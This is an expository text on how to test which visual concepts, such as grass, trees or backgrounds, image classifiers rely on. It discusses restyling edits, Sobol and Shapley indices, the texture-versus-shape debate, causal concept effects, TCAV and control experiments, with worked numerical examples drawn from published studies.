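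Another simple measure is the share of answers that change, whether or not they were right. In the worked example, the edit made six right answers wrong and one wrong answer right. If the classifier also switched from one wrong class to another on two of the three pictures it got wrong both times, nine of the twenty answers changed, or 45%. An edit that makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right has an accuracy drop of zero, even though it changes half of the twenty answers. The share of changed answers can be measured on unlabeled photographs, but it can't distinguish harm from improvement. Tests that apply an edit at several strengths can also use measures such as failure points and relative corruption error.

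All of these measures can miss concepts that substitute for each other. Suppose a classifier recognises a bus unless both the road and the trees are restyled. Restyling only one of them causes no drop in accuracy, although the classifier needs at least one to look normal.

Sobol indices can detect this by treating the edits as factors that vary at random and splitting the variance of the output into a part for each factor and a part for each combination. If the road and the trees are each restyled independently with probability 0.5, the four versions of the picture are equally likely. The classifier gets three of them right, so if the output is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The average output is 1 with the road intact and 0.5 with the road restyled. The variance of these two averages is 0.0625, so the road's first-order Sobol index is 0.0625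 / 0.1875, or one third. The trees have the same index, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two. A factor's total Sobol index is its first-order index plus all its interactions, which makes it two thirds for each concept.

Interactions of this size occur in practice. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, examined a classifier that checks the brand emblems on BMW cars. In their 100 photographs of emblems at different rotations and light levels, brightness alone accounted for 0.229 of the variance in the log-odds of the classifier's output, rotation alone for 0.368, and their interaction for 0.403. These factors affect the whole picture, but the same calculation would work for road and tree styles.

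*CRAFT* (2022) and *FACE* (2025) use total Sobol indices to measure sensitivity to individual concepts. Their concepts are patterns that software extracts from a network's internal activity, and these may not match anything a person could outline.

The standard Sobol calculation assumes that the factors vary independently. This fails, for instance, if one factor switches an edit on and another sets its strength, because the strength has no meaning while the edit is off. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, use Shapley values for such cases. With V(A) for the variance that a set of factors A explains, the Shapley value of factor i is

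φᵢ = average over all orderings of [V(factors before i, plus i) − V(factors before i)].

Each factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the factors can be added. These values always sum to the total variance. In the bus example, the road contributes 0.0625 if it is added first and 0.125 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.09375, which is half the variance, and the trees get the other half.

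Kharyuk and colleagues applied both methods to the activity inside networks, using changes to whole pictures. Mirroring the pictures barely changed a ResNet-18's top-1 accuracy, from 69.67% to 69.62%, but the Shapley values showed structured patterns of sensitivity to mirroring inside the networks. Sharpening also had little effect on accuracy, but its Shapley values were low in the convolutional layers. Internal activity can therefore reveal differences that accuracy doesn't, although a change inside a network may never affect its answer.

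Sobol and Shapley results depend on the range over which each factor varies. Bahr and colleagues rotated the emblem through a full circle, and a narrower range would probably have given rotation a smaller share. Shares don't show how large the effect is. A robust classifier whose output barely varies can have the same shares as a fragile one, so comparing models also requires the total variance or the accuracy drop. The number of edited versions grows quickly with the number of concepts, and testing every combination of five concepts in one style takes 32 versions of each picture.

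## How sensitivity varied between concepts, classes, models and styles in the first study

Santurkar and colleagues measured accuracy drops for four older convolutional networks, two on each dataset. On ImageNet, a VGG16 and a ResNet-50 classify 73.70% and 75.77% of the unedited test pictures correctly. On Places-365, another VGG16 and a ResNet-18 classify 54.02% and 54.24% correctly. The two networks on each dataset are almost equally accurate, so the largest possible drop is similar for both.

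The first study gives drops in accuracy as percentages, such as "by 25%", but its charts plot differences in accuracy, so these figures are most likely percentage points.

### One concept in different classes

Changing the grass lowered the ImageNet VGG16's score on "croquet ball" by 25 points but did not lower its score on "collie". Both classes are among the twenty whose pictures contain grass most often, so a concept can be common in a class without measurably affecting the model's score on it.

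The likely reason is that the two classes have different rivals. Suppose 90% of croquet-ball photographs show grass, but only 3% of ping-pong-ball photographs do. If grass counts as a separate piece of evidence, Bayes' rule gives

odds with grass = odds without it × P(grass | croquet ball) / P(grass | ping-pong ball),

and the last ratio is 30. A collie's closest rivals are other dogs, such as the Shetland sheepdog, and people photograph every breed on lawns. If half the pictures of both breeds show grass, the ratio is 1, and grass is no help in telling them apart. Training rewards a network for using grass in the first case but not in the second.

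The object's size probably matters too. A croquet ball often fills a small part of the picture and the lawn fills most of the rest, whereas a collie is large and has a distinctive coat and muzzle.

Background surfaces such as grass, sea and sand had a large effect on accuracy across classes. The effect of snow is harder to judge. The VGG16 was right on 92.27% of the 246 test pictures that contain snow, far above its overall accuracy, but this may be because skis and snowmobiles are easy to recognise.

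### One concept in two networks

Changing the trees in pictures of three-toed sloths lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 30 points and the VGG16's by less than 5. This is the largest gap between networks that Santurkar and colleagues report in the text of their paper.

The training photographs alone can't explain the difference between the two networks, because both learned from the same ones. Bad masks can't easily explain it either. If the mask for "tree" included part of the sloth, both networks had to classify the same altered image.

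The averages may cover different styles, however, as the published breakdown by style covers fourteen for the VGG16 and eight for the ResNet-50. If the VGG16's average of under 5 points covers all fourteen, its average over the eight shared styles would be less than 5 × 14/8, or 8.75 points, even if the other six had no effect, which is still far below 30.

So the difference probably lies in the networks, though the comparison uses at most fifty photographs. It may not come from the architecture, because Santurkar and colleagues report only one trained network of each design. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, might have relied less on trees.

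### What the new surface adds

Across concepts, graffiti and fall colours lowered accuracy more than wood or metal did. This may be because graffiti and fall colours are vivid, while wood and metal are mostly brown or grey and may look less out of place in an ordinary photograph.

A second comparison is easier to interpret because the class and the concept stay fixed. In pictures of damselflies, giving the plants a floral pattern reduced accuracy 15% more than making them snowy. Both edits remove the plants' usual green, so if that were the only cause, they should reduce accuracy by about the same amount, unless one style hides the plants more thoroughly. Any remaining difference must come from what the floral pattern adds. For example, the pattern may make the classifier more likely to predict another insect that people often photograph on flowers.

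Another test in the same study included a control that separates these two effects. Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects, including a teapot and a mug, on their own, with a blank sheet of paper attached, and with a sheet reading "iPod" attached. A CLIP network recognised the objects with the blank sheet but consistently misclassified the ones labelled "iPod". Since both sheets cover part of the object, the word must have caused the errors. Restyling has no obvious equivalent of the blank sheet, because every style adds its own visual features.

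### The concepts behind a single class

Santurkar and colleagues also looked for the concepts that mattered most to a given class. They found "dress" for the class "groom", "person" for "tench" and "road" for "race car".

The groom is the most debatable of these. A groom is a man at his own wedding, and the bride's dress beside him is often the clearest sign of the wedding. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, describe "groom" as an abstract class that is easily confused with physical ones such as "suit". Without the dress, a person might also see only a man in a suit. A network that uses the dress has learned something close to the meaning of the label, although it will fail on a groom photographed alone.

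The tench is a clearer case of a misleading cue, since a person holding the fish doesn't change its species. The usual explanation is that anglers pose with their catch, so many training photographs show a person. This is plausible, but although Santurkar and colleagues call "person" a commonly co-occurring object, they give no count for tench. Running their own detector over the training pictures would test the explanation. It is consistent with a finding by Alsallakh and colleagues about GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, in which the features separating fishes from other groups of classes included background features. Part of the drop may also come from masks that cover some of the fish along with the angler's fingers.

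For scenes, the published charts give results for both Places-365 networks on the concepts "dress", "bed" and "signboard". Santurkar and colleagues quote no figures for these charts in their text. For ImageNet and Places-365 together, they found that sensitivity generally varies widely both between concepts in one network and between networks for one concept.

It is hard to tell whether a drop on a scene is a fault without knowing the class. For example, dresses are central to a clothing shop but incidental to a ballroom.

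### Colour, and how much the training pictures vary

Style transfer changes colour and texture together, so a drop doesn't show which of them the network was using. To isolate colour, Alsallakh and colleagues converted the ImageNet validation pictures to greyscale, ran GoogLeNet on them and compared the results with those for the originals.

Food was affected most, with measured changes of −67% for dishes, −60% for fruits and −43% for vegetables. Most manufactured things hardly changed, with 0% for both electronic equipment and seats, −1% for measuring instruments and −3% for wheeled vehicles. Exceptions included lifeboats (−84%), tennis balls (−58%), jack-o'-lanterns (−48%) and lipsticks (−42%).

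These figures are not directly comparable with the drops in the 2021 study. For groups of classes, Alsallakh and colleagues report precision, the share of pictures assigned to a group that belong to it. But the errors they describe are mostly food pictures that GoogLeNet classified as tableware, cookware and similar objects. Such errors lower recall, the share of a group's pictures that are assigned to it, more directly than precision. The ranking of the groups is probably more trustworthy than the exact figures.

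They attribute these differences in colour sensitivity to how much each class's colour varies in the training set. Chairs and cars come in every colour, so a network has to learn other cues to recognise them. Colour varies little among lifeboats or among tennis balls, so it works as a cue, even though both classes also have distinctive shapes. For strawberries, the most relevant unit in one of GoogLeNet's intermediate layers responded to red objects, the next two to dots and bumps, and the fourth to triangular natural shapes. GoogLeNet often misclassified both grey and unripe strawberries.

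Rotation followed the same pattern. Turning the pictures by 90 degrees caused a drop of 55% for vehicles and 45% for hoofed mammals, but only 4% for invertebrates. The training photographs show insects and their relatives from every angle, whereas horses and cars nearly always appear upright.

The same reasoning may explain the croquet ball. Croquet balls come in several colours, so no single colour identifies the class, and a plain sphere could be many things. The lawn, however, hardly varies from one photograph to the next. Neither study tested this inference, but one could do so by training a network on croquet balls photographed on carpets and pavements and then repeating the grass edit.

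### Texture or local shape

Much of the debate about what these networks use concerns texture. In the cue-conflict experiment described earlier, Geirhos and colleagues put one object's texture on another's shape, and networks mostly named the texture. GoogLeNet followed shape in 31.2% of the answers that matched either cue, and AlexNet, an older network, in 42.9%. When the same team trained a ResNet-50 on stylised pictures, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%, so the preference depended heavily on the training pictures and was not built into the architecture.

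Geirhos and colleagues' networks also recognised grey objects about as well as coloured ones. This is compatible with the greyscale result for food, because none of their sixteen broad categories, such as "car", "dog" and "chair", was food.

A related experiment suggests why a background surface can have so much influence. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that examine only small squares of a picture and combine the evidence from all of them. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right ImageNet class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of pictures. Such a network gets a little evidence from each square of grass, which can add up to a lot over a whole lawn.

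Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the cue-conflict result on three grounds. The texture pictures contained colour and pieces of outline, so they were not pure texture. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it a larger area than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

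Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting two cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 ImageNet pictures in sixteen categories. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

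| | Shape, 9 pieces | Shape, 36 pieces | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. A network that used only texture should still classify shuffled images well, because each piece keeps its texture, but the ResNet-50 with basic training did not.

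The comparison between shape and texture is less even than it appears in the table. By the team's measurements on ImageNet pictures, shuffling 36 pieces left about 18% of the shape information, while nearly the same smoothing as in the experiment left about 52% of the texture. This makes texture seem less important, because more of it was left intact. Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges across the picture. To measure their effect, the team pasted only the grid lines onto unshuffled pictures. With an eight-by-eight grid, the lines alone cut the basic ResNet-50 to 54.0% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling cut it to 6.9%. The lines therefore account for a good part of the loss, though displacing the pieces clearly does further harm.

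Some of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues treat many bottles standing side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a contour. Burgert and colleagues would call at least part of that pattern local shape.

Which side is right matters little for the 2021 results. Repainting a lawn as snow replaces the grass's colour, texture and blade contours and keeps only the lawn's outline, so both accounts predict that a network which uses grass will make more errors after the edit. The training method matters more. The modern training in the table more than doubled what the same ResNet-50 design kept after fine shuffling, whereas Santurkar and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks with a recipe close to the basic one.

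Burgert and colleagues also examined all 1,000 ImageNet classes separately. In 88.0% of them, shuffling did more damage than smoothing, and in 77.6%, smoothing did more damage than removing colour. Shuffling did unusually little damage to "zebra", "corn", "spider's web" and "stone wall", all of which have a repeating pattern that survives in every piece.

Their list of classes unusually dependent on colour is more surprising. It contains "sunglass", "ladle" and "coffeepot" but, unlike the list from GoogLeNet, no food. At least one entry, "sunglass", may be there because of a labelling problem. ImageNet also has a class called "sunglasses", which Alsallakh and colleagues identify as a duplicate. A network can only guess between the two, so almost any edit could change its answer. The same problem may partly explain any drop for "sunglasses" in the 2021 charts.

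### Noise on the object and noise around it

The 2021 results depend on one segmentation pipeline and one style-transfer network. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues used neither in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022). They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures from 20 classes, which they merged into ten broad ones such as "ship", "bird" and "truck". Paid workers outlined each object by hand, along with 18 attributes such as wheels and horns. The test set has about 5,000 pictures, or roughly 500 per class, ten times as many per class as ImageNet's validation set.

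Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a new final layer for the ten classes, after which every network exceeded 90% accuracy. They added random noise either to the object (the foreground) or to everything else (the background), at seven strengths with ten random draws at each, for a total of 350,000 trials per network.

Write a_fg for accuracy with noise on the foreground, a_bg for accuracy with noise on the background, and ā for the mean of the two. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, is

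RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)).

RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. It divides the gap between the two accuracies by the largest gap possible for their mean. Suppose accuracy is 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background. The mean is 70%, so the gap could be at most 60 points (100% against 40%), and RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. A network with accuracies of 40% and 60% has the same 20-point gap, but its mean of 50% allows a gap of 100 points, so its RFS is 0.20. Without this correction, the measure would mix a network's use of the background with its general tolerance of noise.

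On average, noise on the object did more harm than noise on the background. The class made a large difference, as it did in the 2021 study. For images of ships, several networks of similar size were often more sensitive to noise on the background than to noise on the ship. Moayeri and colleagues also name a second such class, but give it as birds in one place and cats in another. Differences between classes were smaller in some vision transformers.

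Training also affected RFS. ResNets trained to resist pixel-level attacks had the lowest RFS, well below that of ordinary ResNets, and networks trained by contrastive methods such as CLIP's tended to have lower values too. RFS rose with noise strength in transformers but stayed about the same in ResNets.

A background usually covers more pixels than the object, so it receives more noise in total. The results were similar when the team equalised the total noise. The overlap between the RIVAL10 test set and ImageNet remains a weakness, because some networks had already trained on some of the test pictures.

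Adding noise to the whole background can't show whether a network uses the water, the sky or the quay behind a ship, so Moayeri and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each region contributed to an answer. In the pictures where the maps highlighted the background most, they found water and coasts behind ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders around birds. But the maps matched the objects' outlines about equally well for all the networks, even those whose RFS differed greatly, so they are an incomplete guide to what each network uses. Restyling only the sea in the same pictures would test more directly whether water is the cue.

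## When a drop in accuracy shows reliance on the concept

Santurkar and colleagues take the VGG16's 25-point drop on croquet balls to mean that the network doesn't recognise the ball accurately unless grass is present. This conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The edit changed only the concept.
2. The original class is still the right answer.
3. The edit added nothing else that could affect the classifier.
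4. Accuracy fell by more than chance would explain.

If all four premises hold, the classifier relied on the concept, meaning it used the concept to reach its answers. The last premise is statistical and needs enough pictures to establish. The other three can fail without any sign in the accuracy figures.

### How each premise can fail

Suppose the mask for "grass" also covers the lower half of the croquet ball. Turning the grass to snow then whitens half the ball, and an error may only show that the network needs to see the ball. Finding such cases requires a separate outline of the ball, ideally drawn by a person. A mask that is too small can hide reliance on grass, because the strips it misses may be enough for the network to get the answer right.

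The second premise fails for the floral poodle, and it can also fail if the edit is so crude that nobody can tell what the picture shows.

Snow on the ground is evidence for some classes, including "ski". *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a well-known case of a classifier that predicted "wolf" because of snow in the background. Replacing the lawn under a husky with snow may make such a classifier predict "wolf" even if it never used the lawn to recognise huskies.

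Marks left by the editing can also change a classifier's answer. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when researchers black out parts of a picture to see which parts matter. In their example of a flatworm, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a ResNet-50 gave wrong answers such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether they removed the most important regions, the least important or random ones. The black squares make the picture look rather like a crossword. A small vision transformer kept its original answer or gave a reasonable one based on what was left.

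Style transfer leaves marks, such as seams and smeared textures, that are subtler than black squares but also absent from ordinary training photographs. A network could respond to these marks in ways unrelated to grass.

### Losing a helpful cue or gaining a misleading one

Even a clean edit both removes the old surface and adds a new one. Suppose two networks each choose between "fire truck" and "snowplow" by adding up evidence from the vehicle and the ground, and answer "fire truck" if the total is positive.

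| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the vehicle | −1 | +2 |
| Evidence from asphalt | +3 | 0 |
| Evidence from snow | 0 | −3 |
| Evidence from gravel | 0 | 0 |
| Total on asphalt | +2 | +2 |
| Total on snow | −1 | −1 |
| Total on gravel | −1 | +2 |

Both networks are right on asphalt and wrong on snow, by the same margins. Network A relies on asphalt and fails without it. Network B doesn't use asphalt at all, but treats snow as evidence for a snowplow. The snow edit can't tell them apart because it measures only a difference:

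change in total = evidence from the new surface − evidence from the old surface.

Testing on gravel distinguishes the two networks, since network A fails there too and network B does not. Nobody knows in advance which surface is neutral, so it helps to try many. If accuracy falls by a similar amount on snow, gravel, wood and graffiti, the cause is most likely the missing asphalt or marks left by the editing. If it falls only on snow, the snow itself is probably misleading the network.

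The wrong labels also help explain a drop in accuracy. If most of the misclassified fire trucks are labeled "snowplow", snow is probably acting as a cue. Errors spread over "school bus", "minibus" and "ambulance" suggest that the network has lost information it used to recognize fire trucks.

We can learn little about this kind of difference from the size of a response. *DECAF* (You, 2026) compares pairs of pictures that differ in one factor, revealing both gradually from the same blank start. At each stage, it records the difference between the model's scores for the two pictures. Differences with the same sign as the final one count as evidence, and those with the opposite sign count as contradiction. If the final difference is negligible, any earlier differences count as fragility.

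One experiment used tasks in which changing the wall colour preserved, removed or reversed the effect of an object's colour. Across 30 networks, how often the labels swapped had a correlation of 0.961 with the contradiction score and −0.036 with the overall size of the response. A second test compared 72 networks on ImageNet pictures with altered backgrounds, using cases with nearly equal response sizes. The largest of the three components matched separately observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, against 35.0% for size alone, which is about what guessing among three options would give. The method doesn't identify causes. Fragility, for example, could come from unnatural pictures or from a network that was undecided anyway.

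### When accuracy does not fall

A classifier can use a concept even if changing that concept doesn't lower its accuracy. Suppose asphalt adds 3 to the score for "fire truck" and the vehicle adds 4. On a neutral surface the score falls from 7 to 4, which is still enough for the right answer, so accuracy doesn't show that the network used the asphalt. Redundant background cues can also hide reliance. If a classifier recognises a bus as long as either the road or the trees look normal, changing only one of them won't lower accuracy.

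The new style may also be too close to the old surface. Gravel looks similar to a dirt road, and fall colours hardly change a maple photographed in October. A network that relies heavily on these surfaces could pass both tests.

Some styles provide a better cue than the one they replace. A snowmobile on mud may become easier to recognise when the mud is changed to snow. If changing the ground to gravel makes four correct answers wrong, and changing it to snow makes four wrong answers correct, the average change in accuracy over the two styles is zero, even though the network uses the ground in both cases.

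Finally, restyling keeps the concept's outline. A network that recognises a coast by the straight line of the horizon could still detect that line when the sea is restyled to look like wood. A drop of zero therefore shows only that this particular change of look didn't lower accuracy on those pictures.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give a formal definition of what a concept contributes. Let f(x) be a classifier's output for picture x, such as the probability of "bicycle", and let c be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The causal concept effect is

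CaCE(c, f) = E[f(x) | do(c = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(c = 0)],

where E stands for the average over pictures. The notation do(c = 1) comes from the theory of causation and means that someone puts the concept into the picture and leaves everything else alone. Without "do", the formula would compare pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that happen not to.

Suppose half the pictures in a collection contain cars. Bicycles appear in 90% of the pictures with cars and 10% of those without, which makes the correlation between cars and bicycles 0.8. Suppose also that a classifier ignores cars and outputs 0.9 for "bicycle" when there is a bicycle and 0.1 when there isn't. Its average output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on pictures with cars and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 on the rest. The difference of 0.64 makes cars look important, but their causal concept effect is zero because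 adding or deleting a car doesn't change the output.

The definition assumes that one can change a concept without changing any others. Goyal and colleagues point out that this may fail for concepts that exclude each other. Grass and snow nearly do, since a patch of ground can't look like both. Turning a lawn to snow removes grass and adds snow, so a single edit can't show whether accuracy fell because a useful cue was lost or because a misleading one was added.

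It can also be sensible to change a concept together with the things it affects. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses a causal model that links concepts in portraits. Setting "young" to false in that model makes grey hair and glasses more likely, and the generated faces change accordingly. The measured effect of age therefore includes the effects of these other changes. Repainting only the road is like changing someone's age without letting their hair turn grey. It isolates the effect of the road, but it doesn't predict how a classifier will do in a real winter, when the trees and the light change too.

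### Restyling, removing and TCAV

Suppose a network gives "three-toed sloth" an average probability of 0.9 on pictures of sloths in trees. The average falls to 0.7 when someone deletes the trees and fills the gaps with plausible sky, and to 0.5 when someone puts graffiti on the trees instead. The presence of trees then has an effect of 0.2, while replacing their normal look with graffiti has an effect of 0.4. Both figures are correct because they measure the effects of different changes.

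Goyal and colleagues also define their measure for concepts with more than two values, and restyling fits that version better. The tree is present in both pictures, and its look changes from "natural" to "graffiti". If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average difference in f between the two pictures is the drop in accuracy. This average covers only pictures that already had trees, so it doesn't show what adding a tree to other pictures would do. Santurkar and colleagues changed how dresses looked but didn't remove any, so their statement that the class "groom" is sensitive to the presence of "dress" goes beyond what they tested.

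TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, is a widely used score that requires no edited pictures. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe how it works. One collects pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't, runs them all through the network, and records the activity in one of its layers. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups. The direction that points from the pictures without the concept towards those with it is the concept activation vector, v. For a class k,

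TCAV = share of the class-k training pictures for which ∇f_k(x) · v > 0,

where the gradient ∇f_k(x) shows how the score for class k responds to small changes in that layer's activity. The product is positive if a small step towards the concept raises the score.

TCAV's weak point is the direction v, which may point partly towards greenness if most of the tree pictures in the collection are also green. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a model uses only an animal's colour, and 90% of the cats in the collection are white and 90% of the dogs are black. TCAV can still link "cat" to the model's output, because the directions for "cat" and "white" are nearly the same. The score also counts only whether each effect is positive, so a tiny positive effect on every picture gives the maximum score of 1.

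TCAV is still useful for suggesting which concepts a classifier might rely on. In an experiment with 50 people, only 52% could tell from saliency maps whether a network was using the caption or the object in an image, but they could almost always tell from TCAV scores.

### Experiments with generated pairs

Goyal and colleagues tested how far such scores depart from the causal effect, using pictures whose generation they controlled. In one set, each picture showed a single coloured bar, which the classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical, and the concept was colour. When 90% of the horizontal bars but only 10% of the vertical ones were red, the network still learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its answer. TCAV nonetheless gave colour a score of 1.0.

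For photographs that are harder to recolour, they used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and generates a picture from such a code. Their network also took the class and the concept as inputs. One method generated both pictures of a pair from the same code, one with the concept and one without. The other method computed the code for an original picture and generated only the altered version.

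They tried both methods on the bars and on scenes of bathrooms and showers, some of which had an object pasted in. The first column of the table gives, for each of the two classes, the share of pictures with the cue (a red bar or the pasted object). "No intervention" is the difference in output between pictures that happen to have the cue and pictures that don't.

| Cue in each class | True effect | Both generated | One generated | No intervention | TCAV |
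|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Estimates from pairs of generated pictures were close to the true effect every time. TCAV's values are on a different scale, so they need not match the others, but they barely differ between a cue the network ignores and one it uses heavily.

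Comparing an original picture with a generated one was much less accurate than comparing two generated pictures, and in one case gave 0.04 when the true value was 0.39. This may be because two generated pictures share the generator's flaws, which cancel out, while an original and a generated picture differ in those flaws as well as in the concept. Restyling experiments also compare an original with a processed picture, so they could have a similar problem, though their errors might not be in the same direction.

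Goyal and colleagues' experiments with rooms support the earlier explanation for croquet balls and collies. They chose bathrooms and showers because the two are easy to confuse. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the networks tended not to use the pasted object, however well it predicted the label.

On coloured digits, both methods came within 0.005 of true effects between 0.058 and 0.094, while the comparison without intervention gave about 1.6 to 2 times the true value. For faces, there was no true value to compare against, so the team compared its estimates for blonde hair with those from another image generator. Close agreement between two generators is weaker evidence than agreement with the true value.

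They also suggest two checks for any generator. Treating the class itself as the concept should produce a large effect, and adding a random dummy concept should produce none. On the coloured digits, the effects were 0.152 (out of a possible 0.2) and 0.003. A generator that fails either check is probably unreliable, but passing both doesn't prove that its estimates are right.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a diffusion model in which users switch named concepts on and off. The model preserves correlations between features, which should make the pictures more plausible. But if switching one concept also changes others that usually accompany it, comparing the pictures no longer isolates that concept's effect.

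### Controls for restyled pictures

A control is an extra edit that shares some but not all features of the main edit. Three controls require only the masks and the style network.

A concept can be restyled to look like itself, for example by giving a lawn the style of another lawn. The picture passes through the same network and gets the same seams as in any other restyling, but the ground still looks like grass. Any drop in accuracy therefore comes from the editing or from a mask that covers part of the object.

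Another control applies snow to an area of equal size away from the grass and the ball. It shows how much a patch of artificial snow lowers accuracy when the grass is intact. The patch should be about as far from the centre as the grass is, and it shouldn't cover another useful cue. This can be hard to arrange if the grass fills most of the picture.

Testing several images of each style shows whether a result depends on one peculiar pattern. If three snow images cause accuracy drops of 19, 20 and 21 points, the result probably holds for snow in general. Drops of 56, 3 and 1 points have the same average, but they suggest that something particular to the first image is responsible.

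In an ideal case, the edits give a different pattern for each explanation of the croquet-ball errors:

| Edit | Network needs grass | Snow misleads it | Editing marks confuse it | Mask covers the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass to snow | drop | drop | drop | drop |
| Grass to gravel | drop | no drop | drop | drop |
| Grass to other grass | no drop | no drop | drop | drop |
| Equal area elsewhere to snow | no drop | drop | drop | no drop |

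Real results will usually mix several columns. Subtracting one drop from another can't reliably separate them, because causes can combine. Suppose accuracy drops 25 points when snow replaces the grass and 8 points when other grass does. Subtraction would attribute the remaining 17 points to the missing grass. But some of those errors may need both causes. Suppose a picture's total evidence for the right class is 2, the seams reduce it by 1, and the missing grass reduces it by 1.5. Neither loss changes the answer alone, but together they do. The classifier still gets that picture right in the grass-to-grass control, so subtraction attributes the error on snow entirely to the missing grass, even though the seams helped cause it.

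Discarding bad edits also helps. Wang and Lu exclude a pair if the removal failed, other content changed substantially or the edit left conspicuous marks. They also keep only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the score by more than a set amount. This threshold suits their study, which follows influential cues through a network's layers, but the resulting sample can't be used to estimate how often networks rely on a cue.

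### Backgrounds from the same class

A fourth control comes from the experiment in which Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, has 450 test pictures in each of nine broad classes. An algorithm cut out the objects, and the team removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

The version with same-class backgrounds is called Mixed-Same, and the one with backgrounds from random classes is called Mixed-Rand. Both have rough edges and sometimes a thin rim of the original background. The background gap is

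accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

The results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on pictures from the nine classes, show how much this control matters.

| Accuracy (%) | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |

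Both networks lose about 20 points between the original pictures and Mixed-Rand, so without Mixed-Same they would look equally dependent on backgrounds. But the first network's gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand is less than half the second's. The first network loses about 14 of its 20 points when the object moves to a different background, even one of the right kind. Rough edges probably explain part of that loss, and a poor fit between the object and its new surroundings, in scale or lighting for example, may explain another part.

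The other networks showed the same pattern, with a gap of 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet. To find the reason, Xiao and colleagues tried training on finer classes, which narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures, which made no noticeable difference. With 4,050 test pictures, sampling error on a gap of 6 points is at most about 2 points either way, far less than for a single ImageNet class.

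A further test suggests that the gap does measure reliance on backgrounds. A network trained on pictures with random backgrounds had no reason to use them. It scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, so its gap was practically zero. On unedited pictures it scored only 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on the original versions of those pictures.

ImageNet-9 also lets us roughly separate the effect of losing a helpful background from that of gaining a misleading one, because one version of it, Only-FG, shows the object on plain black. The nine-class ResNet-50 scored 89.9% with same-class backgrounds, 84.1% on black and 75.6% with random backgrounds. If black were neutral, losing the helpful background would account for about 6 points of the drop and gaining a misleading one for about 8.5. But black is itself an unusual background, as the flatworm shows, so the misleading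 background's share may be larger.

Choosing the most misleading background for each object gives a more extreme result. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's.

In the same work, Xiao and colleagues report that standard networks need the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly, but this well-known figure doesn't control for the effect of cutting and pasting. They count the pictures that a network classifies correctly in the original but incorrectly in Mixed-Rand. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-9 pictures falls by 32 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand, but it already falls by 12 points on Mixed-Same. Some of the 35% is therefore probably due to cutting and pasting.

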